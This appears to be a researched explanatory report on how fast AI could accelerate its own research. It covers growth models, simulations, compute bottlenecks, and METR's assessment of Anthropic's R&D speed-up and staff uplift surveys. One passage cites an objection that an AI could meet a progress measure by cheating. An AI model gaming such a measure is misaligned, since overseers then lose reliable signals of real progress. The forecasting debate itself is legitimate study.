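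Davidson and Thomas Houlden later worked out a value for r in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their starting point was image recognition, where training efficiency had doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They then made five adjustments:

- They doubled the figure to 2.8, because more efficient training also lets a company build a more capable model, which is worth more than extra copies of the old one.
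- They raised it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and fine-tuning.
- They lowered it to 3, because the computing power available for experiments would stop growing.
- They lowered it to 1.7, because researchers had been picking easy gains that only appeared when they got bigger computers.
- They lowered it to 1.2, on the assumption that returns get worse as software approaches its limits.

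Each adjustment has a sensible reason, but most of the sizes are rough guesses. The last adjustment alone has a large effect. In the basic model, lowering r from 1.7 to 1.2 stretches the whole explosion from 4 to 9.2 times the length of the first doubling. Davidson and Houlden got a value of r between 1 and 2 when they counted only gains in how efficiently a model runs, not in what it can do.

Other estimates fall in a similar range. Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Parker Whitfill with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though they note that the data are limited. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 because they think both software efficiency and research effort have been roughly tripling every year. So the evidence suggests that returns are at or somewhat above the threshold, but a small error could change which side of it they fall on.

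### From better software to more research

The basic model takes for granted that twice as efficient software means twice as much research effort. Cunningham and colleagues don't assume this. They break the loop into links and measure each by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(returns to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on AI capability) > 1

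A weak link can therefore stop an explosion even when r is high. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, the loop is calculated to reach the threshold if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate how much each point has actually raised the labour uplift, which is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported an uplift of about four, which is 9% a point when compounded over 16 points. Reaching 15% a point would have required an uplift of about nine. They think even the reported uplift of four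 is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

This is good evidence that no intelligence explosion was under way at the time of the estimate. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation, because a better model adds less to research while people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be rising.

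An acceleration could also be real but temporary. Suppose training a model has two parts that each use half the computation, and AI researchers are good at improving only one. Even if they eliminate all the computation in that part, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They also think AI could improve rapidly at tasks with quick, checkable answers, such as making algorithms more efficient, while improving much more slowly at other work. There would then be an explosion in software efficiency without a hard takeoff in general ability.

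*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* draws a related distinction between returns to efficiency and returns to capability, and finds that an explosion happens only if the limiting one is above 1. Ord thinks the models may err in the other direction, because many of them describe a growing number of AI researchers who never get smarter. A real company could make its AI researchers smarter whenever that helped more than adding copies, so Ord treats these models as something like a lower bound.

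### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

To estimate how big an explosion might be, Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Each simulation starts when a company deploys ASARA, their term for AI that fully automates AI research. They define it as a system that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers who think 30 times as fast. This increases the company's research labour 900-fold, while its stock of chips stays the same.

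The most important input is how much faster software progress becomes on the first day. The speed-up would be much less than 900-fold, because the AI researchers would get in each other's way and share a fixed supply of chips for experiments. Five human researchers gave direct estimates that implied about a tenfold speed-up in software progress, but their estimates of the separate sources of speed implied a 28-fold speed-up. An analysis for AI 2027 estimated a 5-fold speed-up from AI that could do all the coding and a 417-fold speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden used a range from 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold.

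Doubling the initial speed makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast. With a 417-fold speed-up, the 141-day doubling would take about eight hours, and the basic model would produce a takeoff in days even at r = 1.2.

For r they used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also added an input, p, for how much extra researchers help when they all work at the same time. It changes the formula to

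next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1−r)/r)

The basic model sets p to 1, so twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Davidson and Houlden's median for p is 0.3, which means that twice as many researchers make progress only 23% faster. At r = 2, all the doublings together then take about ten times as long as the first, compared with 3.4 times when p is 1. For them all to fit into four weeks, the first would have to take less than three days, and research would have to start about 51 times as fast as in Ho and colleagues' estimate, rather than 17 times.

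The last input is the distance to the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden estimated that training the first ASARA might take 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They then guessed how far a perfect learner could improve on a person, since people spend little time studying AI, for example, and much of what they study is badly explained. They multiplied such factors together to get a gain of between 10^4 and 10^14, then cut the top of the range to 10^10 in case they had counted some gains twice. In total, they allowed for between 6 and 16 years of progress at recent rates before software hit its limits. In each run, r falls steadily with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

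| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. They estimate that half of recent progress came from adding computing power, so software needs six years' worth of advances to produce three years of overall progress on fixed chips.

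Davidson and Houlden give no probability for a takeoff in weeks. The shortest period they report is four months, and they describe their forecasts as more conservative than Bostrom's view that days or weeks were plausible. Their formula can still be used to estimate what a takeoff in weeks would require. They assume that software, by their measure, has recently doubled every three months, so three years of overall progress takes 24 doublings. With all the inputs at their medians, the first doubling takes 11 days and all 24 take more than six months. With a 32-fold initial speed-up and an r of 2.5, the 24 doublings take a little over three weeks, provided the limits are far away. Their assumptions therefore allow three years of progress in under a month, but only with a speed-up at the very top of their range or several favourable inputs at once.

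### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the AI 2027 forecasters' earlier calculations with a single larger model. It covers AI development from today's systems to superintelligence and includes growth in the supply of chips over that period.

The model first predicts when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding. It starts from data by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and measures the longest software tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take a person. The forecasters extend this trend and adjust it for changes in computing power, AI's help with research, and the possibility that each doubling in task length is easier than the last. They also have to guess what task length AI must reach before it could replace all the programmers.

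Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company soon lacks the chips to run them. From then on, progress depends mainly on what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A researcher with better taste learns more from the same number of chips. The model's next milestone is an AI with the taste of the best human researcher, at which point research is fully automated. The last milestone is superintelligence, an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually every mental task.

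AI with better research taste chooses better experiments, which helps produce better AI, but good ideas also get harder to find. The forecasters based their estimate of how fast taste would improve on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. With their median inputs, this feedback loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, and each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 forecast, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

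With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year in 26% of simulations and in less than three years in 43%. Lifland's own forecast, which accounts for factors the model leaves out, is 30% for less than a year and 60% for less than three.

These figures don't directly show whether a takeoff could happen in weeks, because they start at automated coding, when people still direct the research. A ten-month transition could therefore include a much shorter one from full automation to superintelligence. The forecasters publish no probability that this shorter transition takes weeks. They describe even the fastest simulations, measured from full automation, as "months-long". At the other extreme, the explosion stalls until the company gets more chips.

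### How much of this is guesswork

A result such as 57% is only the share of simulations that came out a certain way when the modellers drew the inputs from ranges they had chosen themselves. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, warn of "garbage in, garbage out", and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. They are least sure how far software is from its limits.

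Their results also depend on how they set up the simulation. In one variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation, and they chose higher values for r and the distance to the limits to match the earlier start. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one year then nearly doubles, from 17% to 32%, though they regard this as consistent with their main conclusion that such an explosion is somewhat unlikely.

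The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that only some of its model's inputs rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its forecasters, trusts the model less on the speed of takeoff than on dates. The final answer also depends heavily on judgement, since Lifland's adjustments raise the chance of a takeoff within three years by 17 percentage points.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for having 33 inputs, because complex models are harder to understand and more sensitive to their assumptions. It points to one input in particular, whether each doubling in task length gets easier, which could move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight inputs. In its sample simulations, software improves very fast but more slowly than an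 exponential, so the doublings take longer over time. A simpler model isn't necessarily more accurate, but the contrast shows that whether a model predicts an explosion can depend on how it is built.

Better data would help only up to a point. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth is heading for a singularity, because that depends on the whole path of growth. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, its growth would keep accelerating, but it would never become infinite. Measurements of AI ability are also noisy, and most estimates of r are close enough to 1 for the noise to matter.

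Even perfect knowledge of the inputs would leave the timing uncertain. Li and colleagues model discoveries as arriving at random, as they do in real research, and hold everything else fixed. If each discovery doubles software efficiency, the explosion that takes 19 months on average has a 90% chance of taking between about 10 and 32 months.

Davidson and Houlden's simulations assume smooth trends, so they leave out both a radically new kind of AI and the possibility that present methods stop working soon after full automation. Davidson and Houlden say the simulations therefore underestimate the chances of both very large and very small intelligence explosions. A takeoff in weeks would be a very large one, and the nearest figure they give is the 12% chance of ten years' progress in four months.

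## Whether chips, experiments and training time would slow it down

In the basic growth model, twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and in a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays the same. Training a new model takes time, no matter how quickly researchers come up with the ideas for it. Some work may still need people after AI systems have taken over the rest. Any of these limits could stretch a takeoff from weeks to months or years.

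### Unlimited researchers and a fixed stock of chips

A researcher who is short of chips can think longer about which experiment to run, or try an idea on a small model first. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, written σ. σ is the percentage by which a company raises its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually stops helping. When σ is zero, they are like taxis and drivers, since a company with ten cars gains nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift.

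Economists usually describe this with the formula

research speed = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here L is labour and K is computing power for experiments. Both start at 1 and have equal weight in this version. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. As L grows without limit, L^(−1) shrinks to zero and the formula gives (½)^(−1), or 2, so an endless supply of perfect AI researchers would only double the speed of research. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a milder bottleneck, with ρ at −0.2 and σ at about 0.83, in which unlimited labour makes progress about 30 times as fast.

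The table applies this ceiling to the 141-day doubling time for software efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025. The calculation is based on ideas never getting harder to find, an assumption that favors a fast takeoff.

| σ | Largest speed-up from unlimited labour | Shortest doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 71 days | 1.9 years |
| 0.67 | 4-fold | 35 days | 12 months |
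| 0.75 | 8-fold | 18 days | 6 months |
| 0.83 | 32-fold | 4.4 days | 6 weeks |

Even the last row is too slow for a thousandfold gain in four weeks. A real company's labour would also be limited. With σ at 0.83, the 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden assume would speed up research only about tenfold.

When σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling on speed, but going faster with a fixed stock of chips takes disproportionately more labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of this kind, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this formula, a 17-fold speed-up on the same chips would take about 170 times as much labour. Tadepalli estimates that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, after accounting for the company's growing supply of research chips.

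These ceilings could rise during a takeoff, because better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Forethought notes that past algorithmic improvements have done this. If doubling software efficiency let a company run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, neither would hold back the other. But this works only while researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability. If they have to test ideas on models close to the best available, each experiment will need more computing power as the best models grow, which cancels the gain.

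### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of σ at leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, and wages from financial statements where possible and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of computing power, they used cloud rental prices for the chips each company was probably using.

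They then looked at how companies responded as researchers became more expensive relative to computing power. In their baseline model, research uses labour and raw computing power, and they estimated σ at 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. Their alternative model replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

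The answers differ because computing power became cheaper while experiments grew larger. The price of computing power fell so far relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it, that wages shrank as a share of their research spending. This is what happens when companies can easily replace labour with computing power. But the largest models grew so quickly that a full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wages. Viewed this way, the same fall in the wage share suggests that companies had to keep paying for experiments because labour could not replace them.

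In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, an explosion depends on whether returns to research are high enough, as in the basic growth model. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each software improvement to make further improvements so much easier to find that human researchers alone could set it off. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu don't say which model is right. The baseline has better data behind it, but if raw computing power were all that mattered, adding the size of each company's training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the result. The alternative has a serious data problem, because they had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments at the same level every year,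 and they warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed much.

The baseline estimate of 2.58 also depends on how chip prices are calculated. It stayed above 1 without the most recent year, with only DeepMind's data, and with data starting in 2020. But it fell to 0.89 with a different calculation of chip prices, which would make labour and computing power complements rather than substitutes.

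### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from statistics of this kind. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, the returns to research, in favour of an explosion. Those estimates, between 1.2 and 1.9, assume that research effort grows in step with the number of AI researchers. But if σ is 1 and computing power makes up two thirds of research spending, only a third of the growth in labour counts towards research effort. Ho and Whitfill would therefore divide every estimate by three, giving values between 0.4 and 0.6, at which progress slows.

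Davidson and Houlden corrected their value of r for the same problem and lowered it by only a quarter. Nobody has measured which correction is more accurate, and whether a model predicts an explosion can depend on which one it uses.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, propose several experiments:

- Give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they manage to improve the software. If those with small budgets do nearly as well, chips are a weak limit.
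- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could do most of their work cheaply.
- Train models on controlled combinations of data and algorithms to find out how much software progress has really come from better data. If most of it has, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely.

They don't expect experiments to settle everything. Testing whether an idea works at the largest scale requires a training run at that scale, which few organisations can afford.

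In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, took a published model design and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

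By Ho and Whitfill's reasoning, this counts against an explosion. Patel draws a different conclusion because the data improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text, work that machine-learning researchers do and AI systems could take over. His reading seems reasonable for text, but it applies less well to fields such as biology, where Chan and colleagues expect progress to depend more on slow and costly feedback from the real world.

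The experiment also stopped at 10^19 operations per model, far below the scale of a leading model, and some algorithms are only useful at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that saves 10% at a small scale but makes training four times as efficient after computing power has grown 100,000-fold. Small experiments would miss most of its value. Past estimates of software progress may also have credited researchers with gains that came from adding chips, which would stop during a software intelligence explosion.

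Davidson thinks this error is small, because companies probably compare each new model with one from the previous year, and training runs don't grow much in that time. In another invented example, a company triples its computing power in a year and measures a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. If it had tested the new algorithms at the old scale, it would have found a 2.5-fold gain. He asks companies to publish both figures.

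In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. So a company can make a lot of progress without ever-larger training runs.

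This doesn't show that it could make the same progress without more chips. A count of the operations used to train a finished model leaves out the experiments researchers ran to design it, which may have taken a lot of computing power. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### Work that still needs people

If people still do 10% of the work at their old speed, and the rest can't go ahead without it, research can be at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. The 17-fold speed-up at the start of a four-week takeoff would require people's share to fall below 6%. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI systems might lack research taste. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days.

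*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models how this limit could rise as AI becomes more capable and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. If that share halves with each doubling of the technology, a tenfold limit rises to twentyfold, then fortyfold. Tasks that resist automation would therefore delay a takeoff more than they would slow its last stage, and progress could speed up sharply once the last few are automated. But there is little evidence about which tasks those will be.

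The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam writes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that companies keep up the present pace only by using exponentially more resources. They may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), he also doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains.

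Naam links to Cunningham and colleagues' model, but his gap is much wider than the one they found, which was less than twofold. If he is measuring the same thing, his figure would mean AI has made engineers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast since early 2025. The true figure may lie between that and the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff report. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

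Patel takes the opposite view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He agrees with sceptics that current AI is worse than people at almost every job, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he thinks AI could become very good at AI research while remaining poor at other work, because AI research, like mathematics, offers many results that a computer can check. Better AI research would then improve AI in general. He expects this to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

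Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty lies in defining a measure of progress that an AI can't satisfy by cheating. Patel answered that good measures already exist. One is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Others are how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that methods developed for one measure often help with others. For example, Google's researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at writing text and generating images.

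That is a good answer to the objection that AI systems would have no target to aim at, but pretraining loss is a less reliable one than he suggests. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model on pretraining in Kaplan's data but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, against 149 for o3. An AI that optimised the loss alone could miss much of what makes a model useful for research. Patel's forecast is also for a year of very fast progress, so even if he is right, it would not by itself mean a takeoff in weeks.

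### How long training takes

Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and adding researchers can't remove this delay. Ho and Whitfill write that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. They would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries can only come after others.

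A company can shorten a training run by using less computation, but the model then improves less. Suppose a run takes 90 days and software becomes four times as efficient. The company can train a model as good as the old one in about 22 days, or spend the full 90 days on a model with four times as much effective compute. Fitting the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, into a one-week run would require software to become about 13,000 times as efficient before the run began.

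Many improvements don't need a new pretraining run. A company can fine-tune an existing model, train it further with reinforcement learning (in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes), or give it better instructions and tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single innovation of this kind often improved performance in particular areas as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. Five fivefold gains would equal a more than 3,000-fold increase, but only if they all applied to the same abilities and didn't overlap, which is a strong assumption.

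Kaplan's data suggest that these later stages can improve a model a great deal. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, as Radar Digital reports, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. The higher scores came from reinforcement learning. Ord expects quick rounds of improvement to run out of gains, but these models show that the gains can be large before that happens. They are weaker evidence about speed, because Anthropic released them over about eight months. People did most of the research in that period, and AIs doing the same work might have needed less time, but reinforcement learning also uses chips and takes time to run.

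So a takeoff in days would have to come almost entirely from changes to existing models or very short training runs. The new kind of algorithm that Byrnes expects could avoid this limit, because a single training run might be enough.

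## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

So far, none of these limits has kept AI research from getting faster. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up.

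### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Some of the scores came from unreleased models, which METR didn't try itself. METR had to request the material piece by piece. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

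The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR defines acceleration as the new growth rate divided by the old one. If the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the acceleration is 2, and the company makes two years of progress at the old rate in one year. For quantities that multiply each year, the comparison uses logarithms. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (Park, 2026), a Korean guide to the assessment, gives the example of something that used to triple every year and now grows ninefold. Its acceleration is also 2, because growing ninefold is the same as tripling twice.

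AECI rose by about 15 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The real uncertainty is wider because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the interval covers only the error in each model's score. METR also analysed the same data in other ways, for example with a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and got figures between 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, and 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

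The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Most of the METR team still settled on an estimate of about 2, and said 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. They were less sure about messier work, such as choosing a research question.

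They also relied on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

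METR disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also depends on AI companies for access, which it could lose by criticising redactions. Neither gives much reason to think the estimate is wrong, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

### What caused the speed-up

Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be progressing in October 2026 without AI, so AI's share of the acceleration can only be estimated. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra 14 points a year, AI contributes about 11 of them. Without AI, the index would rise by about 18 points a year, so AI would be making progress about 1.6 times as fast, rather than twice as fast.

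METR is confident that Anthropic didn't get the speed-up by scaling its training compute faster. It also thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. The employees disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

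Training compute is also only one use of Anthropic's chips. Tadepalli's estimate accounts for the growing supply of chips for research and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR had better data, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders can't tell whether METR addressed this objection.

After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents for that change, because they weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method a year later.

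This is a serious objection, because the pattern also appears in the public version of the index. It would help explain why the acceleration is smaller when METR includes other developers, since OpenAI's faster growth would already be part of the earlier trend. METR agrees that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. The remaining disagreement is about why Anthropic has kept up the faster pace since then.

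Part of the speed-up might also be a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with Claude Mythos being a large step up and the rate of progress otherwise staying the same. The newer internal models make this hard to believe and help raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but a jump could still account for some of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper line after it, and found that the new slope was 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. The distinction matters for any forecast because a steeper slope keeps adding to the lead, while a jump adds to it only once.

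### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, since progress depends on more than their labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her estimate has three steps.

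The first step is to separate software progress from growth in training compute. The growth rate of effective compute, in doublings per year, is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency. If each used to double once a year, effective compute doubled twice a year. If effective compute now doubles four times a year and training compute still doubles once, software efficiency must double three times, so software progress is three times as fast even though overall progress is only twice as fast. If training compute used to grow half as fast as software, the same overall speed-up would require software progress to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

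This step assumes that a given point increase on the index always represents the same number of doublings of effective compute. It also assumes METR is right that growth in training compute has not sped up.

The second step goes from software progress to labour. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of software progress = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

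With the same chips, doubling the speed of software progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. A two- to threefold speedup would therefore require a labour uplift of between 4 and 9.

This result depends heavily on the formula. If labour has an exponent of 0.55, as in Tadepalli's version, the range falls to between 3.5 and 7.4. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which caps the speed-up from labour at twofold, AI couldn't have caused a 2.5-fold speed-up without more chips for experiments. So if METR is right about AI's role, either chips limit research less than some economists fear, or Anthropic's supply of chips grew enough to loosen that limit.

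The third step adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Anthropic is still adding people at roughly the old rate, so AI has to supply ever more labour just to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra makes this adjustment by judgement rather than calculation, and thinks that after several months the uplift needed today is "maybe" about tenfold, but says the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

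A tenfold uplift in this sense would be like every researcher reading, thinking and typing ten times as fast, fitting ten days into each day. This is much more than giving each of them nine assistants, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have got the same effect by hiring any number of people.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, which lowers the result somewhat. If AI has made overall progress 1.6 times as fast, the first two steps, before the adjustment for harder ideas, give an uplift of about four or five, which is at the bottom of Cotra's range.

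### Code counts and staff surveys

In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa had approached the same question using the amount of code that Anthropic's staff write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

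Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with that half, and that coding and other work matter equally. Eight times as much code then gives an uplift of 8^½, or about 2.8. The result changes little if code can replace other work more easily, or less easily, than this formula implies. But code can't be useless without a matching amount of other work. If it were, even instant coding would only free half the day, and staff would at most double their output of everything, including code, rather than write eight times as much.

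The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the true figure is about 1.8, Anthropic's staff produced the equivalent of only 4.4 times as much code as before, and the uplift falls to 2.1. Kwa's own central estimate was about 2.5. Nate Rush, who later became a lead author of METR's assessment, thought that much of the new code might also have very little value. He suggested that staff might have produced only about 2.5 times as much useful code, which would mean an uplift of 1.6 by Kwa's formula.

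The simplest way to measure uplift is to ask the staff, and their answers have risen quickly:

| Period | Labour uplift | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 2 (median), over 3 (mean) | Reports by Anthropic's heaviest AI users |
| April 2026 | About 4 | Anthropic's staff survey |
| April to June 2026 | About 2.5 | Kwa's calculation from code |
| October 2026 | About 12 | Anthropic's staff polls |
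| October 2026 | About 10 | Cotra's calculation from METR's estimate |

Cotra finds it striking that the last two figures are so close. But the polls were informal, with people voting by emoji on the company's Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* made similar complaints about the April survey and asked Anthropic to publish the question and say how long people had spent on their answers. In May, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and added that surveys of this kind rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

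In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers tasks to do with or without AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. A LessWrong thread by wunan uses this result to question the figures Anthropic's staff gave in early 2026.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because those developers had much weaker tools and little practice with them. In a February 2026 progress report, METR described newer data suggesting that AI was helping developers more than in the first trial. By then METR was struggling to run a fair comparison, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The first trial is still a good reason to distrust people's sense of their own speed, since developers can feel faster when the work takes less effort.

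The rise in self-reported uplift may be more informative than any single answer. METR cares more about how quickly uplift is growing than about its level, because a constant uplift can't sustain faster progress once ideas get harder to find. If staff always overestimated by the same factor, a rise from 4 to 12 in six months would still be a real tripling. But the surveys used different methods, so part of the rise could come from how people answered.

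Kwa's figure may also be consistent with Cotra's, because it covers an earlier period and only the help AI gives with code. Still, Kwa had thought that AI might double the pace of research "in the next year or so", and METR estimates that the total acceleration was at about that level in October, three months later.

### How much of the work AI does

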